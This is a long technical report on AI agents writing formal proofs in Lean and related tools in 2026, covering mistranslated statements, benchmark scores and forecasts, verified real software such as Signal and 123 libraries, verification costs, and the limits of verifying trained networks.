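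A wrong translation does little harm in training, because a valid proof of the wrong theorem is still an example of valid reasoning. But when someone wants to know whether a particular claim is true, a proof of the wrong theorem doesn't settle it. Lean will often accept a wrong translation because it checks types, meaning that each expression is the right kind of object. It rejects an attempt to add a number to a theorem, for instance, but it does not check whether a well-formed statement is the intended one.

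The claim that (a − b) + b = a becomes false when it is translated into Lean for natural numbers. The formula looks right and passes the type check, but Lean has no negative natural numbers, so it defines 2 − 3 as 0. For a = 2 and b = 3, the left side is therefore 3. Translating the formula back into English would probably not reveal the error, since it reads exactly like the original. The opposite mistake, including an assumption that can never hold, such as a natural number being below zero, is more dangerous because the theorem is then easy to prove but covers no cases.

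Such mistakes occur in carefully maintained collections. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on formal versions of open problems and found that several had short disproofs because they were misstated. The formal version of the Poincaré conjecture, a result about three-dimensional shapes, lacked one of its hypotheses. AlphaProof Nexus also exposed ambiguities in the original wording of problems. Two Erdős problems asked about the "density" of a set, a word with several technical meanings. After its agent found proofs under one reading, the wording was changed to specify another, and the agent proved the corrected versions too. The agent also solved a problem for real-valued functions, but Ben Green, the mathematician who had posed it, explained that he had meant complex-valued ones.

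A prover can expose a false translation by disproving it, but if a translation is true and weaker than intended, the prover can prove it without any sign of error. As a safeguard for the OEIS conjectures, which Gemini had translated, DeepMind required its agent to prove that the formal definition gave the sequence's known first few terms before attempting a conjecture. People still reviewed the results by hand. Software specifications can have similar test cases.

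Translating proofs has advanced much further than checking what statements mean. In 2026 Gauss, an agent from Math, Inc., produced about 200,000 lines of Lean verifying the optimal ways to pack equal spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. It followed a detailed human-prepared plan for dimension 8 but worked from the original paper for dimension 24. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that a team of agents formalized all seven target theorems from two research papers on Erdős problems in about 27,000 lines. The commercial agent Aristotle failed on both papers after tens of hours.

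The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows what such work requires at the largest scale so far. The first attempts failed. Anthropic writes that the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of theorem statements and their dependencies. Agents used the graph to choose what to prove next and could search plain-language descriptions for results to reuse. The researcher in charge, Tianyi Peng, gave only occasional instructions about priorities.

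Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a human effort to formalize the same theorem, said the project showed that such output is now "robust enough to be built upon". Anthropic's technical account is more reserved about the code's quality and says it is not yet in a form Mathlib would accept. Code of that size may be hard for people to maintain, which matters more for software that changes every month than for a theorem that will never change.

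Formalization can now also accompany new research. *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (Mayer, 2026) answers an open question about text compression. AI agents found the proofs, drafted the paper and translated its results into Lean. Most results cited from other papers are not formalized, so the Lean proofs assume them where needed. Mayer read the main text and checked the main Lean definitions and statements.

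### General models overtake specialised provers

DeepMind built the full AlphaProof Nexus agent because simple loops were doing badly on competition problems when the project began. The team later tried a basic version, in which only Gemini and Lean took turns, on the nine solved Erdős problems, and it solved all nine. AlphaProof on its own solved none, and neither did the basic loop with smaller Gemini models, so the strength evidently came from the general model. The test covered only problems that the full agent had already solved, so it could not show what the basic version would miss. The full agent was also two to five times cheaper on two of the harder problems.

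Later work with newer models supports this. *OEIS Open* (2026) gave general models a simple agent with a command line, a text editor and standard mathematical software, and tested them on the same 492 conjectures. The best model settled 147 with a spending limit of $50 per conjecture, according to the announcement, *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*. This count is not directly comparable with AlphaProof Nexus's 44, because DeepMind counted only conjectures that had passed a manual review. *OEIS Open* used the formal statements as they were, so some of the 147 may be mistranslations.

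Moalla and colleagues, at Meta, tested the question more directly. Their agent, h1, lets a model edit a Lean file, get the errors after each edit and search Mathlib, without imposing a plan. When Lean rejects a finished attempt, a model summarises the findings so far and the work continues, in one case for 95 hours. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive general model, h1 solved 43 of 100 advanced algebra problems, against 34 for Leanstral 1.5, a model trained for Lean. The team could not rule out that the training data for general models included some of the test problems. h1 also failed in all sixteen attempts at the number-base problem that AlphaProof Nexus had solved.

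Engineering around the model still matters a great deal. Gemini 3 Flash solved 69 of 100 competition problems in h1 and 18 in another simple loop. Most of the difference came from practical features, such as letting the model make small edits after each error instead of rewriting the whole proof. These are general features of a good coding agent, and building them takes little knowledge of theorem proving.

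*Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from the formal methods company Galois, describes it as "very surprising" that Anthropic's general coding agent was good at interactive proof. The agent still needed an expert to manage the whole project then. The model that later formalized Fermat's Last Theorem was also general-purpose, and it needed much less direction.

Until about 2024, building a better automated prover required a dedicated project with its own data and specially trained model. Now a developer can put each new general model into the same loop and get a better prover. AI companies will keep improving those models whether or not anyone pays for verification. We can therefore base forecasts of how well machines will write proofs largely on forecasts of AI progress.

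The gain depends partly on what people have already formalized. Tsoukalas and colleagues found that their successes clustered in fields where Mathlib is mature. The Fermat agents proved about 29,500 theorems that Mathlib lacked or that they needed in another form, so gaps in Mathlib may be less of an obstacle than they were even in May 2026. But the agents had a published proof to follow, and no comparable proof exists for most properties people would like to prove about AI systems.

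## Benchmark scores over time

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that researchers use to compare systems with one another and over time. Formal proof suits benchmarks because marking needs no judgement. A system receives a theorem to prove, and a program accepts or rejects its proof.

Part of the rise in the scores below comes from a change in how researchers test models. Over the past two years, they have moved from giving a model one attempt with no feedback towards letting it work for an hour with access to Lean. The same model does much better with the extra time and feedback.

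### Formal mathematics

miniF2F, released in 2021, is a collection of competition problems that people translated into several proof languages. One of them is the inequality 10a ≤ 28a² + 1, which Jiang and colleagues proved from a sketch. PutnamBench is harder. Its 672 Lean problems come from the Putnam Competition, a contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. In one common version, a problem that asks for a number comes with the answer filled in, and the system only has to prove it correct. The International Mathematical Olympiad adds six new problems every summer.

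| Test | Up to 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 39% (2022), about 50% (mid-2024) | 99.6% (August) | 100% (June) |
| PutnamBench | – | 50.4% (August), 87.9% (December) | 100% (August) |
| Mathematical Olympiad | silver-medal standard (2024) | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Most of these results appear in a comparison in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan et al., 2026), which tested EasyProver, a prover from Amazon Web Services. The rows mix different systems, and the 2022 score was in Isabelle, but the pace increased. miniF2F took nearly three years to go from 39% to almost fully solved, while PutnamBench went from half solved to fully solved in one year. EasyProver solved 669 of the 672 PutnamBench problems and all six from the 2026 Olympiad, using Claude Fable 5, a general model, with no extra training.

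Once provers can solve a whole test, cost becomes a more useful measure than the score. Logical Intelligence's Aleph prover solved all 672 PutnamBench problems by August 2026, at an average of about $74 and six hours each. In October, *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) reported solving all of them with Claude Opus 5 at an average of $4.72 each, including the cost of a second session of the model that reviewed each proof. The first average is about 16 times the second, though costs may not have been counted the same way in both.

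### Program verification

*DafnyBench* (2024), the earliest of the main program tests, consists of 782 Dafny programs. It includes each program's specification but removes the hints that Dafny's verifier needs, such as loop invariants. The model has to supply enough hints for the verifier to accept the program.

Vericoding is harder, because the model receives only a formal specification and must write both the program and the proof. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, assembled 12,504 such specifications. One asks for a function that adds two numbers written as lists of binary digits. It defines value(v) as the number that a list v stands for, and requires that the result contain only 0s and 1s and that, for all valid lists v and w,

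value(add(v, w)) = value(v) + value(w).

Bursuc's team gave nine general models five attempts at most tasks, returning the error messages after each failure.

Max Tegmark of MIT, one of the team, gave the main results that November in a talk, *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025). He said the success rate for proving given code correct had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. For vericoding, it was 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust (using the verifier Verus) and 27% in Lean.

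Much of the gap between languages comes from the tools. Dafny passes routine logic to an SMT solver, while Lean needs an explicit proof. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets the same 77 classical algorithms in Dafny, Verus and Lean. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 40.3% in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean. A month later *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) reached 62.3% in Lean, and by October EasyProver had settled all 77. Both of these later results are for an easier task, proving facts about finished programs.

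Errors in *VERINA* (Ye, 2026), a smaller Lean benchmark, distort its scores. The best model in the paper, which first appeared in May 2025, proved 4.9% of the tasks with one try at each. By December 2025, Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* reported that the company's prover had proved 160 of VERINA's 189 statements and shown another 23 to be false. A system that could only prove statements could therefore have scored at most 166, or 88%. EasyProver has since proved or refuted all 189.

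The second test, *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025), also requires the model to write the specification. The model works from a description in English and must prove that its specification is equivalent to a hidden reference version. It then writes a program and proves that the program meets the reference specification. In the original evaluation, the best systems completed every stage on one of 161 problems. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) raised this to as many as 59 with newer agents. It also reported that 80 of the reference specifications were arguably wrong, and Thakur, Lee and colleagues accepted every finding. On problems with sound premises, the best agents succeeded up to 96.2% of the time.

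Newer tests draw on larger collections or on real software. *VeriContest* (2026) has about a thousand competition problems in Rust. When it came out in May, the strongest model could write a correct program for 97.5% of them but prove only 13.8%. By October, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues had translated every problem into Lean, and Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 resulting theorems, at a median of $1.20 and 3.4 minutes each (*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, 2026).

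A newer model and a better procedure both contributed to that jump. Serbanuta's team also ran Opus 5.5 on the 50 problems with the longest Verus proofs, using the benchmark's own method. It proved 18 on the first attempt and 49 when it could revise each proof up to nine times after seeing the errors. Cheap models improved quickly too. On a sample of ten theorems, Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none, while its successor, Haiku 5.5, proved all ten at every setting except the lowest.

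*VeriSoftBench* (2026) takes 500 unproved statements from real Lean projects, whose proofs depend on definitions found only in those projects. Lwin tested ordinary coding agents on only 100 of the statements, and the agents solved 93 to 100 of them. The same agents scored 82 to 89 under a stricter rule that rejected proofs relying on unfinished lemmas or unapproved assumptions elsewhere in the project.

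*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) requires an agent to write the code and proofs for a whole repository, a project of many connected files. A repository counts as solved only if the agent proves every specification within 90 minutes. The best agent, running GPT-5.5, solved 27 of the 43 repositories.

Ganguly's team built the AEGIS benchmark because EasyProver had solved nearly all the problems in older ones. One agent writes Rust solutions to programming problems, a tool translates them into Lean, and another agent writes statements about them. EasyProver proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000 statements, with 30 minutes for each. No person checked the statements, so some of those it left unresolved may be false.

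| Test | First score | Latest score |
|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | 68% (June 2024) | 96%, nine models combined (September 2025) |
| Vericoding benchmark, Lean | 27%, nine models combined (September 2025) | 95% of 423 selected tasks (May 2026) |
| VERINA, proofs | 4.9% (May 2025) | 100% proved or refuted (October 2026) |
| CLEVER, all stages | 1 of 161 (May 2025) | 59 of 161 (May 2026) |
| AlgoVeri, Lean | 7.8% (February 2026) | 100% settled, given finished programs (October 2026) |
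| VeriSoftBench, 100-task subset | 65% (February 2026) | 100% (October 2026) |
| VeriContest, proofs | 14% (May 2026) | 100%, in Lean instead of Verus (October 2026) |
| Vero, whole repositories | 27 of 43 (August 2026) | – |
| AEGIS | 52.7% (October 2026) | – |

The 95% in the second row comes from *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026), an MIT thesis that can also be used to test a forecast.

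### A forecast from two points

Tegmark told the audience that the success rates were "obviously going to get so much better soon". A simple extrapolation puts numbers on this. It uses the odds of success, p/(1 − p), because a percentage cannot pass 100 while odds can keep growing. On DafnyBench the odds rose from

0.68/0.32 ≈ 2.1 to 0.96/0.04 = 24,

which is about an 11-fold increase in a year. Suppose vericoding in Lean improves at the same rate. Its 27% corresponds to odds of 0.27/0.73 ≈ 0.37. An 11-fold increase raises these to about 4.2 after one year, or a success rate of 81%. A second raises them to about 47, or 98%.

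Yao's rerun of 423 of the Lean tasks, chosen for the quality of their specifications, provides an early check. The nine models together had solved 31% of these tasks in September 2025, so the same rate of growth would give about 70% in May 2026. The result depended on the procedure. Ten newer models together solved 32% under nearly the original procedure, with their reasoning switched off. When Yao let GPT-5.4 reason, remember its earlier attempts and search Lean's library, it solved 60% of the tasks within ten calls to the model and 95% within 50.

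The forecast was either 37 points too high or 25 points too low. The number of calls mattered most on the hardest group, 62 tasks about arithmetic with very large numbers. GPT-5.4 had solved 20 of them after 20 calls, 42 after 30 and 54 after 50. A researcher who stopped at 20 calls would have concluded that GPT-5.4 could not solve most of these tasks.

The one-year forecast for the full set of Lean tasks was 81% by September 2026. Scores on VERINA and AlgoVeri passed that level by October, but on tasks that supplied finished programs. Scores rose a lot, as forecast, and the forecast may have been too cautious. This only weakly supports the forecasting method, because small changes in its inputs produce very different forecasts.

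The 68% was Claude 3 Opus's score, while the 96% counts every task that at least one of nine models solved. The best single model scored 89%. The two results were also about 15 months apart, not 12. The 27% for vericoding in Lean also combines results from multiple models, and the best single model scored 18%.

| Scores used | Lean after one year | Lean after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 68% to 96% in 12 months, starting from 27% | 81% | 98% |
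| 68% to 96% in 15 months, starting from 27% | 72% | 95% |
| Best single model: 68% to 89% in 15 months, starting from 18% | 39% | 66% |

Small changes in a score near the top of the scale also change the odds a lot. If the later DafnyBench score had been 97% instead of 96%, the odds would have been 32 instead of 24. A curve of this kind fits any two points exactly, so the fit is no evidence that the curve is the right one. The calculation also applies a growth rate from completing proofs in Dafny to a different task in another language.

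### From saturated tests to open problems

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best systems score close to 100%. Such a benchmark can no longer distinguish good provers from better ones, and the last few failures may reflect errors in the test. One remedy is to set harder problems. Lean's AI formalization leaderboard collects problems that usually have a known solution on paper but were meant to be mostly too hard for the public models available when it launched. Axiom Prover, from the company Axiom Math, has since solved 264 of them.

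Benchmarks made of open problems guard better against memorisation, because the problems have no published answers. They are also harder for models to solve completely. Even the best model tested in OEIS Open left most of the benchmark's conjectures unsolved.

The number of open problems solved is a poor measure of steady progress, because the problems differ widely in difficulty and each stops being open once it is solved. But the results so far show that machines can find new proofs, at least when someone has stated the question precisely.

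### What the scores leave out

Contamination means that a model's training data included the test's answers or something close to them. Solutions to Putnam problems are easy to find online, and Ganguly and colleagues could not rule out that their model had been trained on some. Contamination doesn't invalidate the proofs, but it makes the score a less reliable measure of how the model would do on a new problem.

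Some recent results are less likely to depend on memorized proofs. The Verus proofs for VeriContest have been public since May 2026, but according to Serbanuta and colleagues, no Lean proofs of those theorems existed before theirs. A model might still have remembered a useful loop invariant from the Verus version. Results on new Olympiad problems and open problems suggest that memorization explains only a small part of the progress.

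Task length is a bigger problem for forecasting. Bursuc and colleagues estimate that most of their tasks need under 100 lines of code, whereas the proof of seL4 ran to 200,000 lines. On Vero, GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual specifications but finished only 63% of the repositories. The missing proofs usually clustered around a few invariants that the agent had failed to find. In the runs that Ye and colleagues compared, the pass rate was 84% for specifications that needed no helper lemmas and 51% for those that needed a chain of four or more. Newer models have since overtaken the ones in that study, so these pass rates may already be out of date.

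Production code can be harder still. In *Benchmarks for AI-assisted Formal Verification*, Ehrenborg describes a test built from a widely used cryptography library, where a single proof can take an expert days. GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, reproduced 17 of 65 Lean proofs. Tan also reported weak early results on a benchmark from the same library.

The tests also often leave out features that training code uses, such as floating-point arithmetic, changing internal state and concurrency. Serbanuta's team had to replace a floating-point square root with an integer version because their tools had no model of floating-point arithmetic. AEGIS excludes programs that keep a changing internal state, and Vero has few concurrent programs. High scores on these benchmarks are therefore much better evidence about the ordinary software around a model than about the code that trains it.

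In most of these tests, models are given the specification. VeriContest asked models to write it from a plain description, and the best succeeded on 57% of problems. Newer agents tested by Sosso and colleagues wrote arguably valid specifications for up to 98.8% of CLEVER's problems, but those problems describe small functions, and agents made most of the judgements about validity. Bursuc's team inspected a sample of successful vericoding answers and judged that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations, so those proofs were valid but for a different task from the one intended.

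None of these benchmarks includes proofs about a trained network. A separate annual competition covers numerically stated properties of networks, mostly far smaller than today's language models, but there is no standard benchmark for proving properties of large trained models. It is not yet clear how to build one for behavioural properties, because there is no agreed formal statement of them for a prover to start from.

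## Real software verified with AI

Most benchmark problems are short and self-contained. But in autumn 2026, several groups used AI to prove properties of software that people already rely on, most of it written without proof in mind. Anthropic proved a modest property of 123 libraries, while Google DeepMind proved much more demanding properties of a single program.

### Crash proofs for 123 libraries

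Anthropic worked with Theorem, a company that specialises in formal verification. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously tests widely used open-source software by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random or altered inputs and recording any that make it crash. Each library comes with small test programs, called harnesses, that each pass the fuzzer's input to one function, such as an image decoder.

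Claude's job was to turn these tests into proofs. If P is a compiled harness together with the library it tests, the theorem has roughly this form:

for every input x shorter than 64 MB, P does not crash when run on x.

There are about 2 to the power of 512 million such inputs, so a fuzzer can only ever try a negligible share of them.

Reusing the harnesses also made the specifications easy to write, since each harness already determines which function to examine and the no-crash condition stays the same. Theorem had used this idea before, in a project that translated a Rocq textbook into Lean. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a "task-level specification generator", which produces the specification for every task of a given kind, so that people have to review only the generator. For the textbook, the generator required each translated statement to be provably equivalent to the original. Agents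 translated 97% of the 1,276 statements without help. The rest depended on six very hard ones, which people solved in about 15 hours, and agents then completed the remaining translations. Theorem estimates that writing the proofs by hand would have taken 2.5 person-years, though nobody did so for comparison.

A specification that fits every library must be weak. An image library that decoded every picture as a blank square would satisfy the specification, because it would never crash.

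The proofs are about compiled code, the instructions that the processor runs, rather than the source code that programmers write. According to Keles, the advantages are that nobody has to trust the compiler and that one mathematical model of the processor works for programs in every language. But people do have to trust that model, and another of how Linux runs a program.

Anthropic's model describes a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running under Linux on RISC-V, an open processor design with a fairly simple set of instructions. The program is statically linked, meaning that it contains its own copy of all the library code it uses, including musl, a small version of the standard C library. Anthropic acknowledges, in a passage quoted in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026), that most people run these libraries on x86 or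 ARM processors with glibc, a larger and more complicated C library. So the proofs seldom apply to the exact program on somebody's computer, but they are still good evidence about it, because most programming mistakes would cause trouble on any of these processors.

Anthropic also reports that Claude found bugs that had escaped detection for years. Attempting a proof is a good way to find such bugs, because a proof must cover the rare cases. When a prover fails to show that a program stays within the bounds of an array, the unproved goal often describes the inputs that would take the program out of bounds.

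Smith's headline gives the total size of the proofs as 180 million lines, while Keles writes of "a billion lines of Rocq". They may be counting different things, such as the finished proofs and everything the agents wrote along the way. Even the lower figure is about 1.5 million lines per library, seven times the length of the whole seL4 proof, which establishes a much stronger property. Machine-written proofs are very wordy, so their length is a poor measure of how much they prove.

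### Signal's encryption

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code project set out to prove that the code behind Signal keeps messages secret. No general rule could define secrecy for Signal in particular, so Chaudhuri and colleagues had one agent write specifications in Lean under human guidance. Other agents then searched for proofs on their own, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification.

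The proofs cover the two main parts of Signal's protocol. The first, PQXDH, is a handshake in which two phones agree on a secret key, using methods meant to withstand future quantum computers. The second, the Triple Ratchet, keeps replacing the key during the conversation. This should provide forward secrecy, so that someone who steals the current key cannot read earlier messages, and post-compromise security, so that the conversation becomes private again some time after a theft.

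Cryptographers prove such properties in two ways, and the team used both. A symbolic proof assumes that nobody can break the encryption without the key, and shows that an attacker can't obtain the key by intercepting, replaying and recombining messages. A computational proof is more realistic. It lets the attacker run any efficient algorithm, and shows that the chance of success is tiny as long as certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

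EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) describes what the results cover. The computational proofs cover attackers with ordinary computers. Only the secrecy of the handshake has a proof against a quantum attacker, and that proof is symbolic. The verified program is a small command-line tool linked with Signal's library. It sets up a conversation between two people and exchanges messages, so the proofs don't cover the whole library. They also leave out key generation, which is a serious omission in practice because predictable keys would defeat the rest of the protocol.

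The team also tested its specifications by putting two old bugs back into the code. In both cases the agents proved that the faulty program violated one of the symbolic security theorems. If the faulty versions had passed, the specification would have been too weak to be of much use. Two bugs are a small sample, but the check is sensible and other projects could copy it.

The work took four weeks, and the agents flagged about 1% of the code for people to examine more closely. The announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives the proof's length as over three million lines, while the paper gives it as about 6.5 million. The cost estimates below use the paper's figure.

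Chaudhuri and colleagues describe these proofs as the first to connect the security of a widely used protocol to its unmodified code. Hales's rule against verifying code that programmers wrote without verification in mind no longer seems to hold when AI agents do the verifying, at least for code of this size.

### An x86 program and a new compression library

Signal's proof covers AArch64, the instruction set of most phones. The security companies Zellic and V12 worked with x86, which most servers and many laptops use. It is harder to model than RISC-V. They also used glibc.

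This choice adds a lot of work before the main program begins. Leip estimates that a plain C program runs about ten times as many different instructions before reaching its main function on x86 with glibc as on RISC-V with musl. A routine for comparing two strings takes 14 instructions in the simpler setting and 316, including 45 jumps, in the version that glibc selected for Zellic's processor.

Zellic's project, which combined AI models with expert guidance, began in mid-September 2026. By the end of October it had a proof about complete runs of one program, from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. The proof shows that every run that reaches the main function ends in a specified way. A run may crash during start-up, but the theorem limits what the program can do in that case, including what it can write as output. The proof assumes, among other things, that the processor is the same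 model as in Zellic's test machine, that Linux never refuses a request for memory, and that nothing outside the program interferes with it.

Another approach is to write new code with a proof in mind. The compression library lean-zip, in which an agent later found two faults outside the verified part, was written this way. According to the blog kirancodes.me, ten agents built the library and proved it correct on their own. New code is easier to verify, but it has to replace the old code before anyone benefits. The C version of zlib is built into a vast number of programs, and their developers would have to agree to switch.

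| Project | Software | Property proved | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Theorem | 123 existing libraries | No crashes | RISC-V; chosen entry points; inputs under 64 MB |
| AlphaProof Code | Small program using Signal's library | Secrecy and authenticity of messages | AArch64; two-person chats; no key generation |
| Zellic and V12 | Program using glibc | Runs that reach the main function end as specified | One x86 processor model; single thread |
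| lean-zip | New compression library | Decompression restores the original | Inputs under a gigabyte; trusts Lean's compiler and runtime |

### What a verified library costs

A rough estimate of the computing cost multiplies three numbers:

cost per library = lines of proof per library × tokens per line × price per token.

The line count is 1.5 million if the total was 180 million, or 8.1 million if it was a billion. We can estimate the tokens needed per line from Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which used six billion output tokens for 13 million lines, or about 460 per line. A line of Lean contains far fewer tokens than that, so most of them presumably went on reasoning and failed attempts. We assume a price of $25 per million output tokens.

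On these assumptions, the average library took about 670 million tokens and cost $17,000 using the lower line count, or about 3.8 billion tokens and $94,000 using the higher one. All 123 libraries together would have cost between $2 million and $12 million.

The ratio of tokens to lines is the weakest of these assumptions, because it comes from a different kind of proof in a different language. Crash proofs are repetitive, and scripts may have generated many of their lines without using any tokens, in which case the true cost was lower than the estimate. But the estimate also ignores the price of input tokens, which would raise the cost because agents read a lot of code and many error messages.

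To compare these costs with seL4's, suppose a specialist costs $250,000 a year. The 20 person-years for seL4 would then cost $5 million, or about $575 for each of its 8,700 lines of C. Suppose also that the harnesses exercise 10,000 lines of code in a typical library, though the real average could easily be several times larger or smaller.

| Project | Cost per line of verified code |
|---|---|
| seL4, original proof | $575 |
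| seL4 team's estimate for a second, similar kernel | $170 |
| Earlier landmark projects, median | $98 |
| 123 libraries, if the proofs have a billion lines | $9.40 |
| 123 libraries, if the proofs have 180 million lines | $1.70 |

Theorem calculated that projects such as seL4 and CompCert verified a median of about 2,558 lines per person-year. Theorem has a commercial interest in showing that its new methods are cheaper, but its baseline makes the old methods look more productive than they were on seL4.

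The libraries were between 60 and 340 times cheaper per line to verify than seL4. Much of that gap is due to what was proved, since seL4's proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, and a proof that a library won't crash shows far less. Signal is a fairer comparison because its specification is also demanding. With the same token assumptions, 6.5 million lines would have cost about $75,000 in computing, or 1.5% of the cost of seL4. The paper has nine authors. If all of them worked full-time for the four weeks, their time cost about $170,000, more than twice as much as the computing. These figures exclude any earlier work on the tools.

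Proof counts as practical only if it also costs less than building the software. At the same salary, designing and programming seL4 cost about $63 per line. Kernels cost more to write than most libraries, but even at $9.40 per line, a proof that code won't crash probably costs less than the code itself.

### If prices keep falling

The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. Suppose that the cost of a crash proof falls at the same rate. If C is today's computing cost and H is the cost of human work on each library, the total after t years is

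C / 13ᵗ + H.

The first two rows of the table leave out human work. The third assumes prices fall more slowly, and the last adds one week of a specialist's time per library, at a cost of about $4,800.

| Assumptions | Today | One year | Two years | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 million lines, 13-fold fall | $17,000 | $1,300 | $100 | $8 |
| A billion lines, 13-fold fall | $94,000 | $7,200 | $560 | $43 |
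| 180 million lines, 3-fold fall | $17,000 | $5,700 | $1,900 | $630 |
| 180 million lines, 13-fold fall, plus a week of human work | $21,800 | $6,100 | $4,900 | $4,800 |

At $8 per library, developers could prove their code free of crashes every time they changed it, much as they now run tests. The last row is more realistic for anything that needs its own specification. In that row, human work makes up over three-quarters of the total cost after one year, so further falls in the price of computing hardly matter.

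Epoch AI's figure describes benchmarks, where a small new model often matches last year's best one at a fraction of the price. The cost of long proofs may not fall as fast if only the most expensive models can keep track of a whole library. Cheaper models do show signs of catching up. Haiku 5.5, for example, proved all ten sample theorems that its predecessor had failed to prove. Newer models can also need fewer tokens for the same work, as Claude Opus 5.5 did compared with Opus 5 on the same 36 tasks, and this lowers costs even if the price per token stays the same. Still, a 13-fold fall every year for three years would make the same proof about 2,200 times cheaper, so the three-year column is more an illustration than a forecast.

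Developers may also use the effort they save to prove stronger properties. Once it takes almost no effort to prove that an image library never crashes, someone will want to prove that it decodes images correctly. This requires a longer proof and a specification of the image format, and a person has to check the specification.

### The software around a model

AI systems depend on libraries like these. A program that passes users' files to a model first has to unpack archives and decode images, and an attacker could use a memory error in that code to take over the machine. It is now possible to prove that such components don't crash, and a large AI company could probably afford to do it.

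AI companies have also begun to use formal methods on their own tools. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building AI agents. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed bug fixes, including some for race conditions, which are errors that depend on the order in which concurrent operations happen to run. Tolmach and Klaus think such runs are very good at finding bugs but do not establish that the code is correct. Claude wrote its own formal model of the software, and a proof about that model applies to the real code only if the two match. Anthropic's other project avoided this problem by working on compiled code, where the proof is about the instructions themselves.

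A complete sandbox is harder to verify than a library. It usually runs many things at once, while the RISC-V and x86 proofs cover only single-threaded programs. It also relies on the operating system to keep programs apart. The library proofs assume that Linux behaves as the model describes, so they would not reveal a flaw in Linux that let a program escape. The proof of seL4 shows that people can verify a small kernel, but Linux has thousands of times as much code. An AI company that wanted a fully verified sandbox soon would do better to build it on a small kernel than to wait for a proof of Linux.

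These projects also fall short of some of the standards for practical proof. Specialists set up all the large efforts on existing code, so there is little evidence yet that ordinary engineers could do the same. A proof about compiled code also applies to only one binary, so it may not cover the next version deployed. A new version of the compiler can rearrange the instructions even if the source hasn't changed, and agents would then have to repair the proof. Those repairs may come to take little work, but none of these projects has published a record of keeping its proofs up to date through a year of releases.

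The results on speed are more encouraging. The Signal work took four weeks, and Zellic's first results took about six, including the time to build its processor model and proof machinery. Both would fit into many release schedules. Proving that single-threaded components are free of memory errors and crashes now mostly requires more engineering, and could plausibly become routine within a year or two.

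### Why the method does not carry over to trained networks

Ordinary code can be verified because programmers write it in a way that shows why it is correct. For example, a function that copies a message of n bytes into a 16-byte space first rejects the message if n > 16. It then copies byte i to position i, for i from 0 to n − 1.

To show that the function never writes outside its space, a prover needs to know that i < 16 at every step. The loop guarantees i < n, and the check guarantees n ≤ 16. Together they give

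i < n ≤ 16.

The proof uses the check for the purpose the programmer intended. Compilation makes the code longer and harder to read, but the check normally remains as a comparison and a jump.

The proof also yields a short summary stating that the function writes only inside its space, whatever message it receives. Anyone proving something about a larger program can cite this summary instead of analyzing the function again. Reusing checked results made a large difference in Theorem's textbook project. When a model tried to translate a statement along with everything it depended on, it never succeeded with more than nine dependencies at once. When the model could rely on parts that Lean and Rocq had already checked, it had to handle only one new statement at a time, and agents worked through chains of up to 61 dependencies.

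A trained network has no comparable parts to cite. In a typical layer, each output is a weighted sum of the inputs,

yⱼ = wⱼ₁x₁ + wⱼ₂x₂ + … + bⱼ,

followed by a simple function such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The program that calculates this is a loop, much like the one that copies a message. Claude could probably prove that it never reads outside its memory, and the proof would hold for any weights at all. This is what makes it manageable, since the prover can ignore the weights completely.

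But the weights determine what the network does. Two networks can run on the same program, one labelling stop signs correctly and the other labelling them as trees, and the memory proof holds for both. To tell them apart, a prover has to reason about the weights. No programmer chose w₃₇ to make the network recognise octagons, and usually no line of the program checks whether the image contains one. What the network has learned about octagons may be spread over thousands of weights that also affect its other answers. The prover can't easily divide the problem into small functions with a summary for each, because nobody knows what most of the summaries should be.

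Cheaper tokens help when a proof is long but its steps are familiar, as in the 123 libraries. For a network, the prover may have to track ranges of possible values through every layer at once, and small uncertainties can grow until the ranges are too wide to prove anything. Solving that problem takes better mathematical methods, or networks trained to have more structure, rather than more tokens.

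## Proofs about training and inference code

The programs that train and run a network are ordinary code, unlike the network's weights. Developers would like to prove four things about these programs: that they compute the true gradient of the loss, that each fast operation written for a graphics processor (GPU) matches a simple reference version, that the compiler preserves the code's meaning, and that the deployed program is the one they specified. None of the projects described here proves all four for a large model.

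### The gradient of one layer

The smallest possible layer has one weight w and one bias b. For an input x it predicts wx + b, and the loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the right answer y:

L = (wx + b − y)².

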